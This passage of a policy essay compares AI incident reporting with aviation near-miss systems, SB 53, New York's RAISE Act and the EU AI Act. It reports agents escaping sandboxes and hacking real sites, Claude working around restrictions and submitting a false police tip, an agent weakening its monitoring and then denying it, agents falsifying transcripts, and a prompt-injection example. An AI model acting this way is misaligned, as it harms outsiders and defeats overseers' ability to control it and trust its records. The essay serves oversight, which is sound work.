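Completely cutting off internet access also fits Morone and Woodhouse's advice to limit the possible damage before learning by trial and error. OpenAI adopted this rule gradually. It blocked all outside connections from the affected systems on 20 July, then allowed some research to use the internet under supervision, and banned all internet access for frontier training after the September escape. Starting with a strict rule in August and relaxing it as evidence arrived would have been closer to what the NIH did with recombinant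 DNA.

### Anthropic's incidents and its delay

Sabin notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

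A company can miss such actions for a long time. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so nothing happened that would have drawn attention to it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. A company will find a mistake like this only if it reviews its records without waiting for a complaint.

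Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This broad remedy protects outsiders even from behavior that nobody has thought to test for. But Anthropic announced it eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, which had shown what could happen when a model under test reached the internet. Anthropic could have learned from that failure sooner. By the time of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had also had problems with its attempt to supervise internet access instead of ending it.

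Because of the suspension, evaluators now have to imitate the internet, and models may recognize the imitation. Anthropic will therefore learn less about how Claude behaves on real websites, but it will also be less likely to harm the people who run them. This trade-off is sensible for the most capable models as long as nobody can say in advance how much damage those models might do.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. The delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

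In Lifland's analysis of the announcement, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect may be this small partly because a large training run is only one part of progress, and the research behind it continues during the delay. Other companies can also keep working.

The delay could still help Anthropic learn, because the company gets six more weeks to study its present models before it trains a new one that may make some of its findings obsolete. At the pace of Chen and colleagues' experiments, six weeks is enough for about 2,000 attempts at an alignment remedy on each chip. The value of the delay depends on whether Anthropic finds and fixes faults that it would otherwise have carried into the next model. A fixed delay has the weakness that it can end without better evidence of alignment, whereas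 OpenAI made the hold on its largest run depend on such evidence.

### How the two schools would read the record

Much of what OpenAI did after July fits high-reliability theory. Responders on call can now end an experiment, as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, and restarting a run requires separate approval. The company constantly tests its defenses, publishes embarrassing failures and has given up time and a product for safety. Anthropic went further by acting without waiting for an accident, as high-reliability theorists think a careful organization should.

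They would criticize OpenAI's monitoring before July, when the company watched its models mainly where it expected trouble. They would probably also hesitate to call either company highly reliable, because carrier crews understood their technology almost fully, while OpenAI could not explain why its agents had weakened their monitoring.

Sagan would probably see a familiar pattern in the events before July. Different teams held different pieces of the evidence, staff chose the least disruptive interpretation of an ambiguous alert, and the company repaired a component without asking what else the failure meant. He would also notice that OpenAI had excluded its own response from the independent investigation.

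He might also be suspicious of OpenAI's description of the break-in as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The description lists impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. If each occurred independently one time in ten, all three would coincide one time in a thousand. But OpenAI's own data show that they were connected, since agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they worked on them for longer. If the other two conditions usually accompany an impossible task, all three could coincide nearly as often as impossible tasks occur.

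The altered evidence at Malmstrom also has a counterpart among AI agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors rely on. Even so, investigators now have to consider that the machine may have edited its own log, which investigators of earlier accidents did not.

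Sagan's reading fits the months before the break-in better, because OpenAI had clear evidence three times and failed to learn enough from it. It fits the later months less well. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped its most important work, even though the escape did little harm and a company protecting its own interests would have had good reasons to call it minor. Both companies also disclosed failures that outsiders might never have discovered. But the two schools would agree that it is easiest to be careful a few months after a scandal, and the coal mines and drug companies that became safer or more cautious after a failure did not stay that way.

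The amount of computing power used for monitoring will be a good sign of whether the same thing happens here. OpenAI's monitors use about a fifth as much as the models they monitor, and that capacity could otherwise go to research or customers. After a long period without alarms, someone at the company could argue for using less. The argument will look strongest either if the monitoring has worked or if the models have learned to avoid setting it off.

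## Whether outside reporting can supply the missing lessons

Each AI company has had few serious failures to learn from, and it can often keep them to itself. If the companies shared reports of their incidents, each could learn from the others' failures, and failures would be harder to conceal. Airlines had a similar problem in 1974, when a TWA plane hit a mountain near Dulles after United's warning about the mountain had not reached the crew.

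### How aviation collects near misses

In 1975 the FAA set up a program for reporting mistakes and near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send their accounts to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read the reports, sometimes phone for details, and remove anything that could identify the sender. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and publish many of the accounts in a database that anyone can search.

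The FAA encourages reports by offering limited immunity. It will not normally fine or suspend a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days. The offer covers only unintentional violations that involved no accident or crime, and it excludes pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation it learns about from another source. The FAA gives up little, since it would otherwise never have heard about many of these mistakes.

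NASA has received about two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. These numbers don't measure how often a given error happens, because people choose whether to report it.

The effect on safety is also hard to isolate. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and instruments were also improving. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. American airlines had the reporting system throughout the period that Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied, yet they largely missed the warnings of new kinds of accident.

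The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA, which it often criticizes, and it can compel companies to hand over evidence. American law bars lawyers from using the board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, so its investigators can name a cause without deciding who pays. Victims' families can still sue the airline using other evidence.

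### What AI companies must report by law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
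2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

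Only the deception clause can apply to a near miss, so a developer could lose control of a model and not have to report it if nobody was hurt. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

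The deception clause comes closer to covering OpenAI's October case, in which an agent weakened the company's monitoring and then falsely denied it. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on whether the incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI makes that judgment first. Outsiders may never find out whether it filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

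New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition but shortens the main deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Like California's law, it allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force as of December 2026. Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

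The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer that signs the code must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer must also look for incidents in news reports and research papers, and analyze their root causes. The code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so it might have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

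The Act sets similar deadlines for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. But the EU has postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the legal definitions and found that the EU's is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although collecting them is a normal part of detecting danger in other hazardous industries.

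| Arrangement | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Only some deception by models |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Only some deception by models |
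| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | No |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Concerning model behavior, even if its significance is uncertain | The public | 6 or 12 business days, with a slower track for complex cases | Yes |

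SB 53 also bars developers from punishing safety staff who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. This part of the law is most like NASA's system, but its threshold for reporting is much higher. A pilot only needs to think that something went wrong, while an employee needs grounds to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

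### What companies have promised

OpenAI's framework, announced in September 2026, covers much more than the laws do. Fried and Sabin report that any employee may flag a suspected case, and that staff who are overruled when they argue for disclosing an incident can appeal to senior leaders. One of the first disclosures described a model that searched public code for other people's exposed access keys and made up earnings figures when it could not obtain the real ones. No law in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to report this.

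OpenAI's deadlines are less strict than they look because the company decides which one applies. It promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organizations generally go on the slower track, and these are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI may give early notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

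Outside assessors working inside a company can find failures that it has missed or would rather not report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will do this. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.

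Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Sam Altman's September pledge to give them the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than that pledge. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently.

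Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is valuable because readers will at least know where evidence is missing. But the restriction on what employees say could matter a great deal. The most important unanswered question about the July break-in is why the warnings in May and June led to so little, and the people who received those warnings are the best source for an answer.

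Neither the laws nor the assessors give AI companies a quick way to warn one another. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not, so warnings might not reach two of the largest developers.

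### Two late notices

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In the other case, the Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip Claude submitted in July.

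SB 53 would probably not have required a report in either case, because nobody died or was hurt and neither incident clearly involved a model deceiving its own developer. New York's law uses the same definition, so it would have made no difference. Under the EU code, a breach of health records might count as a serious incident, but the report would go to European officials. OpenAI announced its framework after the Medicare breach, and a case involving a foreign government's data would probably have gone on the slower track anyway.

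Even a strict reporting law would have helped only after the company knew what had happened. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. If Anthropic took 50 days to find the false tip and ten to report it, a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the two months by only a week. The two companies could have saved more time by reviewing their agents' actions sooner.

Aviation has an advantage that AI companies cannot easily copy, because a pilot who descends too early usually knows it by the time the aircraft lands. When an AI agent makes a mistake on somebody else's website, the agent may be the only witness, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents sometimes falsified their own transcripts. Automated monitors can't entirely replace human witnesses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported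 38.3% of the incidents.

Both delays also harmed the people who most needed a warning. Under the laws, reports go to regulators, who may not pass them on. A simpler rule would require developers to promptly tell any organization whose systems their agents have entered, even when the damage was small. It would also bring in more information, because the Australian government and the Philadelphia police could check their own records for effects the developer couldn't see.

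### Whether lawsuits make companies careful or quiet

On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

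The case for liability is that a developer otherwise bears only part of the harm from its mistakes. OpenAI staff who let the June evaluation continue were risking other companies' servers as well as their employer's time. If OpenAI has to pay for damage to others, its managers have a stronger reason to stop the next doubtful test. A lawsuit can also uncover facts that voluntary investigations leave out. OpenAI excluded its own response from METR's investigation, but a court can order it to produce the relevant messages.

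The objection is that companies may write down and publish less if their words can be used to sue them. OpenAI's admission that it should have responded sooner is useful to other developers but also to California's lawyers, so a cautious legal department would have deleted it.

The fines in SB 53 give a company little financial reason to report an incident that it could hide. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If a company thinks the state has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed incident, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. Lawsuits after a disclosure could easily cost more than that. A company that conceals an incident does also risk angering its customers and staff if the truth comes out.

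The law also doesn't separate the people who collect reports from the people who punish companies. It gives no immunity to a developer that reports promptly, and it lets the attorney general, who sues for the penalties, share incident reports with other parts of the government. In aviation, pilots send their reports to NASA rather than the FAA to keep these roles separate.

Copying aviation's immunity would be a mistake, though, if it excused AI companies from paying for the harm they do. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful even when the FAA waives a penalty, because they are aboard the aircraft, whereas an AI company can harm strangers far away. A better model is the rule for accident reports, which keeps the report out of suits for damages but leaves the company liable on other evidence. Companies could then report candidly. Engineers who report their own mistakes could have something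 closer to a pilot's immunity, since they would otherwise risk their jobs and gain little.

So far, there is little sign that the legal threats have silenced anyone. The FTC began its investigation in the summer, and both companies kept publishing failures through October. But outsiders can't count the failures they left out, and California's suit is too recent to have had much visible effect. Checking again in a year could show whether OpenAI's reports have become shorter and vaguer.

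### From reports to lessons

Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. Somebody has to work out what caused the incidents, and the reports may not contain enough information to do so. California's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. That is enough to alert an official, but not enough for another developer to tell whether its own model has the same fault.

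Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the causes of an incident into faults in how developers built the system, conditions in which it was working, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer may have failed to filter what the agent reads, the page was malicious, and the agent mistook the page's text for a legitimate order. The paper says investigators need the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning, and details of the system and the tools it used to decide which of these to fix. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this information because they rely on voluntary and public sources.

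Even a developer with full access to its own systems may not be able to determine what caused a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have done harm together. A pool of short reports would probably have recorded only that a chatbot had become too agreeable.

Aviation investigators also classify organizational causes, such as poor supervision. Sidhu and colleagues similarly want companies to preserve records of who approved a change and how staff passed on a concern. Other developers might learn more from such records of the break-in at Hugging Face than from the technical details, since OpenAI has already fixed the weaknesses its agents used.

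Incidents are also hard to count. If one model makes the same mistake for a thousand customers, that could be one incident or a thousand, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled which. A regulator that counted each customer would think a widely used model far more dangerous than an equally faulty one with few users.

The results also have to reach other developers in time. From 2027 California will publish a summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with companies' names removed and the details combined, but only once a year. The TWA crew needed United's warning within six weeks. Removing names works less well for AI than for aviation. NASA can publish a pilot's detailed story because hundreds of thousands of pilots might have written it. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so almost any useful detail would identify the company. The companies may therefore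 have to accept that others will recognize them, which makes legal protection for the reports more important.

### When the first event is the catastrophe

An example with invented numbers shows how much perfect sharing of lessons from near misses could help. Five companies build models with the same dangerous fault. At each company, the first sign of the fault has a 90% chance of being a near miss and a 10% chance of being a catastrophe, and a company that has a near miss always learns how to fix the fault. If each company has to discover the fault for itself, the chance that at least one suffers a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five learn the fix immediately after the first near miss at any of them, the chance falls to 10%.

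That is a large improvement, but better reporting could not reduce the risk below 10%, because one time in ten the first event across the five companies is the catastrophe. If the fault never causes near misses, the risk stays at 100% however well the companies share information. A model that behaves well until it can win by behaving badly would have a fault of this kind. To lower the risk further, developers would have to produce the warning themselves, such as by testing the model in a simulation it believes is real, or limit the damage that a first failure can do.
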